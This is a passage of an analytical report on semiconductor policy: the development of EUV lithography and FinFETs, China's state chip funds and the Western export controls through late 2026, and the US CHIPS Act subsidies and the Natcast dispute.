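| 1993 | Ready for commercial use by 2007, if it proved practical |
| 1997 | Needed in production by about 2002 |
| 2003 | Intel's pilot production in 2007–2008 |
| Mid-2000s | Production machines by 2009 |
| Outcome | First products from Samsung and TSMC in 2019 |

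The 1993 forecast comes from the Office of Technology Assessment, and Intel's comes from Halfhill (2003). The earliest forecast was more realistic than the one made when industry took over.

Scaling continued after 2002 because immersion and repeated exposures let chipmakers keep using 193-nanometre light. DARPA's own account, Defense Media Network's *The Intertwined History of DARPA and Moore's Law*, says that the agency funded lens materials and photoresists for 193-nanometre lithography in the late 1980s and early 1990s. By backing more than one method, the government helped chipmakers wait for EUV but also made EUV less urgent.

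By 2005 many specialists had lost patience with EUV. One conference speaker predicted that "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." In 2006 ASML shipped prototypes to IMEC, a research centre in Belgium, and to a college in New York State, where researchers made the first EUV test chips in 2008. Samsung received the first pre-production machine in 2010. Its price was about $120 million, compared with the $15 million to $20 million that ASML and Nikon had quoted in 2001.

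### The light source

The hardest remaining problem was making enough light. A photoresist needs a certain amount of energy per square centimetre, so a weaker source means a longer exposure. According to NIST's white paper, processing 100 wafers an hour required 115 watts of usable light with a very sensitive resist, and 180 watts with one that needed twice the energy. Even less sensitive resists could require well over 200 watts. Relying on a very sensitive resist was difficult because it also had to print lines with smooth edges.

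Suppose a $120 million machine runs for 30,000 hours over its life. At 100 wafers an hour, its purchase price comes to $40 per exposure. If the light source produces a tenth of the required light, the machine handles about 10 wafers an hour and the cost rises to $400 per exposure. No chipmaker would pay that if it could get the same result from a few DUV exposures.

With a good light source, EUV can reduce the number of lithography steps. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip needs 34 steps with DUV machines but only nine with EUV. Chipmakers could therefore reach the 7-nanometre node without EUV, but EUV mattered more for later nodes, where the number of DUV exposures would have kept rising.

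ASML was short of cash by 2012 and asked its largest customers for help. Intel committed about $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC about $1 billion each, in return for shares in ASML and a better chance of getting the machines they needed. Later that year ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer so that it could work on the light source more directly. ASML and Cymer solved the problem with help from Trumpf, and ASML shipped its first production system in 2013. Products made with EUV went on sale six years later.

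Intel had supported EUV for longer than any other chipmaker and put the most money into ASML, but Samsung and TSMC used its EUV machines first. Intel was struggling with its new processes and did not start using EUV in production until 2023.

VerWey thinks that policy had little or no effect on EUV's timetable after about 2006. The white paper had argued in 2011 that no single company could afford to develop all the missing tools for masks, and that the government should contribute. Industry eventually developed the tools without that help, so public money was not essential at that stage, though it might have saved time. The US government has since returned to EUV with an award to xLight, a start-up developing another kind of light source.

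### Public and private spending

Nobody seems to have published a complete account of what EUV cost, but the known amounts are still useful for comparing public and private contributions at different stages.

| Source of money | Purpose | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Energy Department's contribution to Sandia's project | 1993 | $9.3 million a year |
| Public | DARPA's programme for all kinds of advanced lithography | 1991–2005 | about $1 billion |
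| Private | Intel's own EUV research | approved 1992 | $200 million |
| Private | EUV LLC's first agreement | from 1997 | $250 million |
| Private | Extension of that agreement | to 2005 | up to $65 million |
| Private | Intel's investments in Nikon and Cymer | early 2000s | $110 million |
| Private | Chipmakers' investments in ASML | 2012 | about $6 billion |

The private amounts before 2012 total about $625 million, less than DARPA spent on lithography. But DARPA's money also supported rival methods. The table omits what ASML, Nikon and Canon spent, as well as the public money for the Japanese and European programmes and for the weapons research of the 1980s. The $6 billion overstates research spending because part of it bought shares.

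Private companies paid most of the cost of turning EUV into a product. Public money made up a larger share at the beginning, when small sums could sustain research on an unpopular idea. EUV is therefore better evidence than most earlier cases that governments keep scaling going. It gives less support to the claim that they set its pace, because the main obstacle by 2012 was the light source, and it is unclear whether another year or two of progress in the 1990s would have removed that obstacle sooner.

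### A transistor with a fin

EUV makes it possible to print smaller transistors, but small transistors also have to switch off properly. As the channel gets shorter, the gate loses control over the silicon that lies deeper down, and current can leak underneath. The leakage is roughly proportional to

10^(−threshold voltage / S)

where S is how far the gate voltage has to fall to cut the current tenfold. At room temperature, S cannot be less than about 60 millivolts in a conventional transistor. If the threshold is 300 millivolts and S is 60, the current falls by a factor of 100,000 when the gate voltage drops from the threshold to zero. If poor control by the gate raises S to 90, the current falls by a factor of only about 2,000. The second transistor leaks almost 50 times as much.

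A FinFET turns the channel into a thin upright fin and wraps the gate around three sides. All the silicon in the fin is then close to the gate, so S stays closer to its minimum. The designer can reduce leakage, or save power by lowering the threshold and supply voltages. The sides of the fin also carry current, so a fin 10 nanometres wide and 35 high, with 80 nanometres of surface under the gate, can carry more current than a flat channel of the same width.

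DARPA started a programme in 1995 to develop transistors smaller than 25 nanometres, and Defense Media Network credits it with the FinFET. Chenming Hu, Tsu-Jae King and Jeffrey Bokor led the work at the University of California, Berkeley, where their group demonstrated working devices in the late 1990s. DARPA's target was well beyond the industry's immediate needs, since chipmakers were then moving to the 250-nanometre node and could still improve ordinary flat transistors.

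The idea came partly from private research in Japan. Digh Hisamoto and colleagues at Hitachi had built a transistor with an upright channel in 1989, and Hisamoto later worked with the Berkeley group. DARPA's money helped develop the idea and show that it could work at very small sizes, but FinFETs might well have reached factories without that money.

Intel announced in May 2011 that it would use a version of the FinFET called Tri-Gate at its 22-nanometre node, and processors with the new transistors went on sale in 2012. Intel had spent years on its own research, because a processor needs more than a billion good transistors, not just the few that are enough for a laboratory success. Samsung and TSMC were making FinFETs in volume by 2015.

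Chipmakers also had an alternative to the FinFET, a flat transistor built in a very thin layer of silicon on top of an insulator. It reduces leakage much as a fin does, by leaving little silicon far from the gate. Without the FinFET, the leading companies might have used more of these transistors or accepted slower progress for a few years, but it seems unlikely that scaling would have stopped completely.

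### From public research to the factory

The lag is longer for EUV than for the FinFET by any reasonable measure:

| | EUV | FinFET |
|---|---|---|
| Start of public research on this use | 1988 | 1995 |
| Convincing demonstration | 2001 | about 1999 |
| Adoption by a leading chipmaker | 2019 | 2011 |
| Total lag | 31 years | 16 years |
| Lag after the demonstration | 18 years | about 12 years |

The lag for EUV depends on the starting date. It would be 38 years if counted from the imaging experiments of 1981, and 25 if counted from the Energy Department's national programme in 1994. The EUV and FinFET demonstrations are also not quite equivalent, because the EUV laboratories built a large machine while Berkeley made individual transistors.

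The FinFET took less time to develop than EUV, partly because chipmakers could make it with improved versions of the equipment they already had. Intel could do much of the development in its own factories. EUV needed a new light source, new mirrors, new masks and new resists, and a delay in any of them could hold up the rest. Suppliers also had to spend money for years before they had a product to sell.

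These lags make it hard to judge research policy from the current pace of scaling. If chipmakers introduce a new node every two years, they go through eight nodes in 16 years and about fifteen in 31. They could therefore use ideas from earlier research to keep that pace for a decade or more after a government stopped funding long-term research.

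## 2014–2026: China's state programme and the export controls against it

The Chinese government began investing heavily in chips in 2014, when the country's factories relied on foreign machines for almost every step of chipmaking. A 2006 national science plan had already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, but with less funding.

### Three funds and five targets

Much of the money has come through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which buys shares in chipmakers and their suppliers. It has had three phases:

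| Phase | Year | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2014 | about 139 billion yuan |
| Two | 2019 | about 204 billion yuan |
| Three | 2024 | 344 billion yuan |

The total is roughly $95 billion, enough for about five leading-edge factories at $20 billion each. According to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, the government also expects the fund's third phase, which concentrates on lithography and its suppliers, to attract 1.38 trillion yuan of private money, four times the phase's own capital. Companies also get grants, tax breaks and free land. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone.

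In September 2015 the government published a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, its plan for advanced manufacturing. The roadmap set these targets for chipmaking tools:

| Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm processes to be Chinese | before 2020 | almost certainly missed |
| Half of the lithography machines for 90 nm to be Chinese | before 2020 | almost certainly missed |
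| 30 percent of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm processes to be Chinese | before 2025 | probably missed |
| Production of immersion DUV machines | before 2025 | began in 2026 |
| Production of EUV machines | before 2030 | prototypes only |

The verdicts in the first three rows are inferred from broader figures. CSIS calculates that Chinese companies supplied 9.6 percent of the chipmaking equipment bought in China in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein puts their share at about 15 percent. Nearly all the equipment they supplied was for older nodes. Chinese companies may have had a larger share of some categories, but that share is unlikely to have reached half four years earlier.

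By 2025 Chinese chipmakers had replaced many foreign machines for etching, polishing and depositing thin films with domestic ones, and the Chinese company Naura had become the world's sixth-largest toolmaker by revenue. Chinese lithography lagged far behind. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, had machines for 90-nanometre chips, but few customers used them. An executive at another Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that one factory's SMEE machine still did not work properly after a year.

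The state had more success with chips than with the equipment and materials used to make them. Bernstein judged in 2024 that China would probably beat its 2015 targets for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment and materials. Chinese factories could expand quickly because they could buy foreign machines.

### The controls up to 2023

American policy towards China had been looser than CoCom's towards the Soviet Union. China could buy chipmaking machines some years behind the leading edge, and the machines it could buy improved as the leading edge advanced.

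In April 2018, the Trump administration restricted sales of American-designed chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. The restriction did not cover chipmaking tools, but it alarmed Chinese leaders and executives, who saw how much damage the loss of foreign chips could do.

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced foundry, had ordered the most important chipmaking tool, an EUV machine, from ASML. In July 2019 American officials persuaded the Dutch government to cancel the export licence, according to CSIS, and ASML never delivered the machine, which would have been China's first.

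In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List of restricted buyers. This stopped SMIC from buying American equipment needed only to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. Much chipmaking equipment works for both old and new nodes, so SMIC could still buy a good deal of it.

The rules of October 2022 went much further. Some of them applied to the whole of China, not just to listed companies. American citizens and residents now also needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China. Besides delivering machines, foreign toolmakers had trained Chinese staff, helped to plan factories, and sometimes developed advanced processes under contract. Chinese toolmakers had been free to buy American components and hire American experts, and the new rules restricted both.

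Under American rules alone, Chinese chipmakers could still have bought equipment from Japan and the Netherlands. In early 2023, both countries agreed to tighten their own export controls. Japan's took effect that July, and the Dutch controls, which covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines, followed in September. The three countries' rules did not match exactly, but the new controls closed the most obvious way around the American ones.

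### The rules in late 2026

In December 2024 the Commerce Department added about 140 organisations to the Entity List and put controls on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment. By 2025, according to Nikkei Asia, ASML needed a licence to sell any immersion machine to China.

The newest American rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and mainly concerns chips for artificial intelligence (AI). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. The rule also makes it harder for a foundry to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.

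Congress may soon tighten the controls on tools as well. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would restrict immersion DUV machines and name five Chinese companies in law. Tom's Hardware points out that only Congress could loosen the Act's restrictions, whereas any administration can change the existing rules to be less strict by itself.

On December 8, 2026, the House and Senate each released a draft defence bill that included the act. *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) describes the main terms. Allies would have 150 days to match American controls on advanced equipment, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. Servicing machines in Chinese-owned factories would require a licence. Foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt, and the rules would expire after five years.

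As of December 9 the act was not yet law. The Dutch trade minister was in Washington lobbying against it, and one Democratic senator had suggested that the proposal was too broad and might be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The European Union's trade commissioner also objected to one ally imposing export rules on another, whereas CoCom had made its decisions jointly.

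### How SMIC reached 7 nanometres

SMIC makes 7-nanometre-class chips with ASML's immersion machines, according to Wccftech's *China’s Chip Industry Depends on One Key Piece of Equipment from ASML*. By the resolution formula, these machines cannot print dense lines narrower than about 36 nanometres in one exposure. If the gaps are as wide as the lines, the centres of neighbouring lines are at least 72 nanometres apart. In a typical 7-nanometre process, the closest wires are about 40 nanometres apart and the transistor fins about 30.

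A factory can print every other wire at a spacing of 80 nanometres and then print the missing ones in between. The second exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the first. If the wires and gaps are each 20 nanometres wide and the second set lands 4 nanometres to one side, the gaps become 16 and 24 nanometres. The narrow gaps are more likely to cause a short circuit.

Fins 30 nanometres apart are too close together to print in two exposures, because each exposure would still have to print fins only 60 nanometres apart. A factory can instead print a row of ridges 120 nanometres apart, coat the sides of each ridge with a thin film, and dissolve the ridge, which leaves two thin walls in its place. Repeating the process with the walls as the new ridges gives four lines for each original ridge, 30 nanometres apart. The factory then needs further exposures to cut away the unwanted parts of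 the lines.

ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip needs 34 lithography steps with DUV, against nine with EUV, and the extra steps raise the cost. If each step spoiled 1 percent of the remaining good chips, 71 percent would survive 34 steps and 91 percent would survive nine. If each spoiled 2 percent, the figures would be 50 and 83 percent. The extra steps also occupy machines that could be processing other wafers, and most require more etching, cleaning and inspection.

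SMIC doesn't publish yields for these chips. Nikkei Asia reports that both SMIC and CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, lost a significant share of their chips by trying out Chinese equipment. These losses come on top of the cost of multiple patterning. SMIC's 7-nanometre production still relied on foreign tools from before the controls.

SMIC was following a route TSMC had proven in 2018, when it began volume production of 7-nanometre chips without EUV. SMIC's chips appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023, about five years later, which is close to the lag the CIA had estimated for Soviet microprocessors. By then TSMC was using EUV to produce 5- and 3-nanometre chips, and it has since added a 2-nanometre process. SMIC could also use multiple patterning to go beyond 7 nanometres, but each further step would need even more exposures.

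### Chinese immersion machines

On July 27, 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was manufacturing immersion DUV machines. Reuters soon identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which had taken in teams from leading Chinese lithography start-ups. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive the first machines before the end of 2026.

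The five machines Aishengna plans to make in 2026 are few for "mass production". *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares them with 130 a year from ASML, presumably counting only immersion machines, since ASML sold 279 DUV machines of all kinds in 2025. On that basis, Aishengna's planned output is about 4 percent of ASML's in 2026 and 15 percent in 2027.

If an immersion machine exposes 200 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year, it makes 1.4 million exposures. At 34 exposures per wafer, that is enough for roughly 3,400 finished wafers a month, so five machines could handle about 17,000 and 20 could handle nearly 70,000. A factory could finish more wafers by using other machines for the exposures that don't need immersion. But Aishengna's machines will probably be slower and break down more often than ASML's. The source who spoke to Reuters expected them to need further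 testing and said they were far from matching ASML's models.

A factory with a Chinese immersion machine would still have to import most of its photoresist, mainly from Japan. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the resist that immersion machines use, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

Chinese announcements of this kind also call for caution. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, said in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that China had announced a lithography machine with the same type of light several years earlier, but that he had yet to hear of a factory using it in mass production. The July 2026 reports are more specific, because they name customers and give delivery dates. The evidence will be much stronger if SMIC uses the machines for ordinary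 production in 2027.

### A 15-watt light source

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up founded two years earlier, showed a prototype EUV light source at a trade fair in Shanghai. Like ASML's, it uses a laser to produce plasma. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) reports that it delivers just over 15 watts, can run continuously for 100 hours, and uses 90 percent Chinese components.

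ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018, almost 17 times as powerful as a 15-watt source, and its newer ones are more powerful. A machine needs 115 watts to process 100 wafers an hour with a very sensitive photoresist, so one with 15 watts of usable light would process about 13. If that machine cost $120 million and ran for 30,000 hours, its purchase price would come to about $300 per exposure, compared with $40 at 100 wafers an hour.

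The prototype gets its 15 watts from a 1,000-watt laser, so at the same efficiency a 250-watt source would need a laser of nearly 17,000 watts. The extra heat and tin would also make it harder to keep the nearby mirror clean. Similar problems held up ASML and Cymer for years after they had a working source.

Langdao expects to bring its technology to market in three to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The experts Jo interviewed doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. They also suggested that a weak prototype might be publicised to persuade the United States and its allies that the controls were futile, to show the state some return on its money, or to attract new investors.

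China has built a prototype of a complete EUV machine, but the machine has not produced any chips. The American laboratories finished their full-scale prototype in 2001, eighteen years before the first commercial products made with EUV. Chinese engineers should need less time because they know that EUV works and which methods succeeded, and they can hire people who have worked on it. But they have to replace Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer as well as ASML, and the 2030 target looks unachievable for more than a few test machines.

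### What forecasters expected

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that China would produce immersion machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s at the earliest. The following month, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff article, noted that the first machines were due within the year.

Whether the forecast was wrong depends on what "commercial-scale" means. Five machines that still need testing would not meet most definitions, but twenty working machines in 2027 might. If output then doubled every year, it would pass ASML's 130 by 2030. On that schedule, the forecast would have been about five years too pessimistic. But making the machines fast and reliable is harder than building more of them, and ASML needed long experience in its customers' factories to do it.

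Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese progress in lithography might take five, ten or fifteen years. He thought the resulting machines were unlikely to compete with ASML's but would be good enough for China. Even after the news of July 2026, James gave 2038 as the date for a viable Chinese machine capable of 7-nanometre work. That date can be consistent with deliveries in 2026, because a machine that prints 28-nanometre chips in single exposures might not be accurate enough for the repeated exposures needed for 7-nanometre chips.

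Investors reacted more strongly than most specialists. ASML's shares fell more than 7 percent on the day of the first report, although Reuters' source saw no immediate commercial threat. Investors may have been more worried about ASML's Chinese sales in the 2030s than about those in 2027.

### Lost and gained sales

Toolmakers fund most of the research on future machines with revenue from current ones. Export controls that cut this revenue could therefore slow scaling everywhere, including in the countries that imposed them. Up to 2024, however, toolmakers' sales to China rose while the controls were in force.

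CSIS found that the six largest toolmakers, which are American, Dutch and Japanese, generally increased their sales to China faster than their sales elsewhere between 2016 and 2024. Chinese chipmakers bought machines early because they expected tighter rules, partly because American officials had announced that they would update the rules every year. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and the Dutch toolmaker ASM said that Chinese customers would soon buy less while they put the machines they already had into use.

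Chinese companies spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to a congressional report cited in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. That was 39 percent of the main suppliers' revenue. China accounted for 41 percent of ASML's machine sales that year, and Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* puts its share of ASML's revenue in 2025 at 33 percent. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that China's share of total sales was about 16 percent in the first half of 2026. These figures may not all measure the same thing, but China's share of ASML's business clearly fell.

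A falling share does not necessarily reduce ASML's money for research, because its other customers were buying more. ASML's finance chief said in 2024 that the company bases its sales forecasts on how many wafers the world needs, not on which country processes them. If SMIC can't make an advanced chip, TSMC may buy another machine and make the chip instead.

The argument is weaker for the machines that make older chips. China has been building factories for these chips partly to become self-sufficient, and it may build more than the world needs. If controls stopped some of those factories, nobody elsewhere would have a reason to replace all of them, and toolmakers would permanently lose the orders for the rest.

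The research firm Morningstar estimated that the MATCH Act could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Morningstar added that ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere because demand was so strong. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the cost to ASML at up to $9 billion.

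Suppose ASML lost €6 billion a year in sales, or 18 percent of its 2025 total of €32.7 billion. If it spends about 15 percent of sales on research and kept to that proportion, its research budget would fall by €900 million, or by €300 million if it sold two thirds of the affected machines to other customers. ASML could also protect its research by accepting lower profits. The loss probably would not delay a new generation of machines by much while other demand is strong, but the effect would be larger in a slump.

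The controls had a clearer effect on where American companies make their machines than on their revenue. The early rules often covered only goods shipped from the United States, so companies could keep selling by shipping from other countries. CSIS found that the three largest American toolmakers' sales in China were 1.6 times the value of American chipmaking equipment exports to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that the three companies still earned $19 billion in China in 2025, although direct shipments from the United States fell by 34 percent.

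### Did the controls slow China or hasten substitution?

Critics say the export controls gave China a reason to build its own chipmaking tools. The combined revenue of China's five largest toolmakers rose by 473 percent from 2019 to 2024, or about 42 percent a year, and four of the five had record profits in 2024. Nikkei Asia credits the controls with creating a golden era for these companies, because almost all leading Chinese chipmakers switched to local equipment wherever they could.

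CSIS disputes the claim that the controls spurred China to build its own chipmaking tools. China's targets for replacing foreign tools date from 2015, before the controls, and its toolmakers' revenue and research spending were already growing very fast. The growth in research spending slowed a little after 2021, while the controls were becoming much stricter. China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines for making them without any American controls to provoke it.

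Fast growth before the controls doesn't prove that the controls had no effect, since growth might have slowed sooner without them. Stockpiling also complicates the figures, because a chipmaker that has just stockpiled foreign machines will buy fewer Chinese ones for a while. CSIS acknowledges that its data cannot settle the question.

There is good evidence that the controls, or the fear of them, changed what chipmakers did. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC faced no significant American controls, but it assigned more than 800 people, including some at its suppliers, to remove American technology from its production. Chipmakers also began giving local toolmakers data from their best foreign machines. An engineer at the toolmaker Naura told Nikkei Asia that customers shared the settings they used so that Naura could tune its own equipment.

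A Chinese chipmaker that can't count on foreign machines has to buy local ones, put up with their faults and help to correct them. The American stepper makers that SEMATECH supported never had customers who were forced to do this. Subsidies alone do not seem to have produced this cooperation, given how little SMEE sold in its first two decades.

Gregory Allen argues in the CSIS report that no change in American policy would persuade China to give up its goal. If the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, he writes, China would buy them, copy them and go on building its own. The comparison fits the government's aims better than those of Chinese chipmakers, which have to earn money. Before the controls, they had a strong commercial reason to buy the better foreign machine even when their government wanted them to buy a Chinese one.

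The evidence that controls slowed China is strongest for the most advanced chips. SMIC had an EUV machine on order in 2019 and still has none. It would probably be well past 7 nanometres, or at least making 7-nanometre chips at lower cost, if it had EUV and the help foreign toolmakers used to give. CSIS also finds that American controls set back Chinese flash memory and the design of smartphone chips, though perhaps only temporarily.

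Foreign governments have controlled lithography machines more tightly than any other chipmaking tool, and China has made the least progress on them. But they are also the hardest tools to build, so the controls may not explain the slow progress. For the machines that etch wafers and deposit films, the controls more likely sped up the switch to Chinese-made machines, because Chinese companies were already fairly close to a usable product and mainly lacked willing customers.

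The MATCH Act's limits on servicing could sharpen the trade-off. China's ASML machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, and five or even 20 Chinese machines a year could not soon replace them, so Chinese output of advanced chips might fall. But chipmakers would have even more reason to help Aishengna. ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the act could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation.

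### A second effort and the pace of scaling

Rivalry with the United States has so far led China mostly to fund the repetition of work already done elsewhere, whereas rivalry with the Soviet Union led the US government to buy chips that nobody had made in quantity before. An immersion machine in Shanghai adds to China's capacity, but ASML and Nikon have been selling such machines for about twenty years. This spending does not advance the leading edge, and neither did Soviet copies of Intel's chips.

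The effort could still hurt research at the leading edge through prices. If Chinese toolmakers take the market for older machines, foreign companies will lose profits that they now spend on research for newer ones. Meghan Harris, a former official in the first Trump administration, warned in Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies were becoming competitive abroad and would be hard to stop. Cheaper tools would, however, benefit buyers by lowering the cost of older chips.

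China might also find something new, because it has a strong reason to try methods that Western companies have dropped or never needed, such as other ways of generating EUV light or of joining several less advanced chips in one package. Japan's VLSI project, also an attempt to catch up, supported the development of Nikon's steppers, which American companies could buy and learn from using. A better Chinese machine would reach other countries' factories more slowly, if at all, because of the present controls and China's own push for self-sufficiency.

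## 2020–2026: chip subsidies and their revision in the United States, Europe and Asia

While trying to keep advanced chipmaking out of China, the United States also tried to expand its own. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for Congress (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023), reports that American factories had about 36 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 but only 10 percent in 2020, and that none of them could make the most advanced processors. During the pandemic, carmakers cancelled chip orders, lost their place in the queue to electronics companies, and had to cut production. Congress authorised a subsidy programme at the start of 2021 and funded it in August 2022 with the CHIPS and Science Act.

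### What the CHIPS Act paid for

The Act provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors:

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | $39 billion | 74% |
| Research, development and related training | $11 billion | 21% |
| Defence research and prototypes | $2 billion | 4% |
| Work with allied governments | $0.5 billion | 1% |
| Other training | $0.2 billion | under 1% |

Congress set aside $2 billion of the money for factories for older kinds of chips. It also allowed up to $6 billion to cover the cost of loans and loan guarantees, which could support up to $75 billion in lending.

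On top of the $52.7 billion, chipmakers got a tax credit worth 25 percent of what they spent on building and equipping factories. Congress raised it to 35 percent in July 2025. For a $20 billion factory, the increase is worth $2 billion if all the spending qualifies. Of the 19 companies with final factory awards, 15 each received less than that in grants and loans. To get the credit, companies have to start construction before December 31, 2026.

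American chip factories need help partly because other governments subsidise theirs. *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites a study that found a factory costs 25 to 50 percent more to build and run for ten years in the United States than abroad, with foreign incentives explaining 40 to 70 percent of the gap. If a factory abroad costs $30 billion over that period, the same factory would cost $7.5 billion to $15 billion more in the United States. A 35 percent tax credit on $20 billion of construction and equipment is worth $7 billion, which covers nearly all of the smaller gap but less than half of the larger one.

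### Location or technology?

Sargent and colleagues list six congressional concerns behind the CHIPS Act. Five were China's rise, weak domestic production, reliance on East Asia, disruption from the pandemic, and jobs. The sixth, and the only one about scaling itself, was whether chips would keep getting better and cheaper.

By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans for 40 factory projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). About 59 percent of the grant money was for leading-edge logic chips such as processors, and another 20 percent was for leading-edge memory.

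A subsidised factory can make advanced chips without advancing the technology. TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan and later takes them to Arizona. It began volume production of 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, and its second Arizona factory is due to start making them in 2027. Intel is a partial exception because it develops its processes in the United States, so a grant for a factory could leave it more money for research.

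The CHIPS Act's research money averaged more than $2 billion a year over five years, compared with up to $100 million a year for SEMATECH, but much of it was for purposes other than making transistors smaller. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductor R&D Programs* lists the government's spending plans as of mid-2025: about $6.4 billion for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, $3 billion for advanced packaging (joining several chips closely together), and about $0.5 billion for measurement and computer models of factories.

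### The factory awards after the change of administration

In March 2025 President Trump urged Congress to abolish the CHIPS Act, arguing that tariffs would do more to persuade companies to build. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators that grants should be 4 percent or less of a project's cost. Congress kept the Act and raised the tax credit in July.

As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no factory award that the government had publicly cancelled or reduced. TSMC and Micron met Lutnick's 4 percent threshold for grants as a share of investment by promising to invest more. TSMC's planned American investment rose from $65 billion to $165 billion, so its $6.6 billion grant fell from about 10 percent of the total to 4 percent. The government gave Micron another $275 million. These promises are weaker evidence of new factories than they look, because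 a company can postpone the later factories.

Companies without a signed contract did worse. Twelve had only preliminary agreements when the administration changed, and public records showed no final award for any of them by June 2026. Their agreements totaled about $1.6 billion, nearly half of it for Wolfspeed, which makes power chips.

### Natcast and the research centre

The Act required the commerce secretary to set up the National Semiconductor Technology Center as a consortium of government and industry. In 2023, officials encouraged the creation of an independent non-profit, later called Natcast, to run it. On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, the Commerce Department signed a long-term agreement to give Natcast up to $7.4 billion. According to Manufacturing Dive, about $6.3 billion was for the centre and $1.1 billion for work on packaging.

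Some of Natcast's planners had IMEC in mind, the Belgian research centre that received one of ASML's early EUV machines. Zhang (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* that IMEC began in 1984 with only government money but got 75 percent of its budget from industry by 2024. The planners hoped that Natcast could eventually support itself too, as SEMATECH had.

Lutnick voided the agreement on August 25, 2025, and put the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, in charge of the centre. Three planned research facilities lost their funding:

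| Facility | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Albany, New York | Give researchers access to EUV machines, including High NA |
| Arizona | Test new ways of packaging chips |
| California | Support chip design and collaboration |

The Albany facility had opened the month before, and the government had initially planned to spend up to $825 million on it. The building is part of a research complex that dates from 1997, and New York State had committed $1 billion to expanding the complex.

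A former Commerce Department official told Zhang that the facilities would have filled the gap between small university experiments and a company's own production line. EUV and the FinFET each took more than a decade to get from a convincing demonstration to mass production. Few universities or start-ups can buy an EUV machine, so shared access could have let more of them test new materials and transistors. It is harder to say whether shared access would have shortened the wait for mass production, because large chipmakers already have their own machines and can also work at IMEC.

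### Was Natcast legal?

The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 allows a federal agency to establish or acquire a corporation to act for it only if Congress has specifically authorised this. *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that Congress had not authorised Natcast. It pointed out that Congress had asked for a consortium without mentioning a corporation. Elsewhere in the same legislation, Congress had explicitly told the energy secretary to set up a non-profit corporation.

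The Commerce Department had tried to stay at arm's length by choosing a committee, which then chose the trustees who formed Natcast. But the department gave those trustees a 249-page guidebook with ready-made bylaws, and one of the trustees had worked for the department and helped choose the committee. The lawyers therefore treated the department as Natcast's real founder.

The same office had earlier advised informally that the arrangement was legal, but warned that the question was close. It now said its earlier reasoning was wrong. It also noted that Natcast had drawn only $50 million of the $7.4 billion, which meant that few others could have relied on the agreement.

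Lutnick also called Natcast a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists, and the Department of Commerce complained that the agreement lacked the usual clause that lets the government end a contract when it chooses. Manufacturing Dive found that many of Natcast's leaders had long careers in the industry. The group's chief executive had spent more than 36 years at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, and its head of research more than 35 at Intel. Former officials told Zhang that Natcast's independence was meant to protect long-term research from yearly budget fights.

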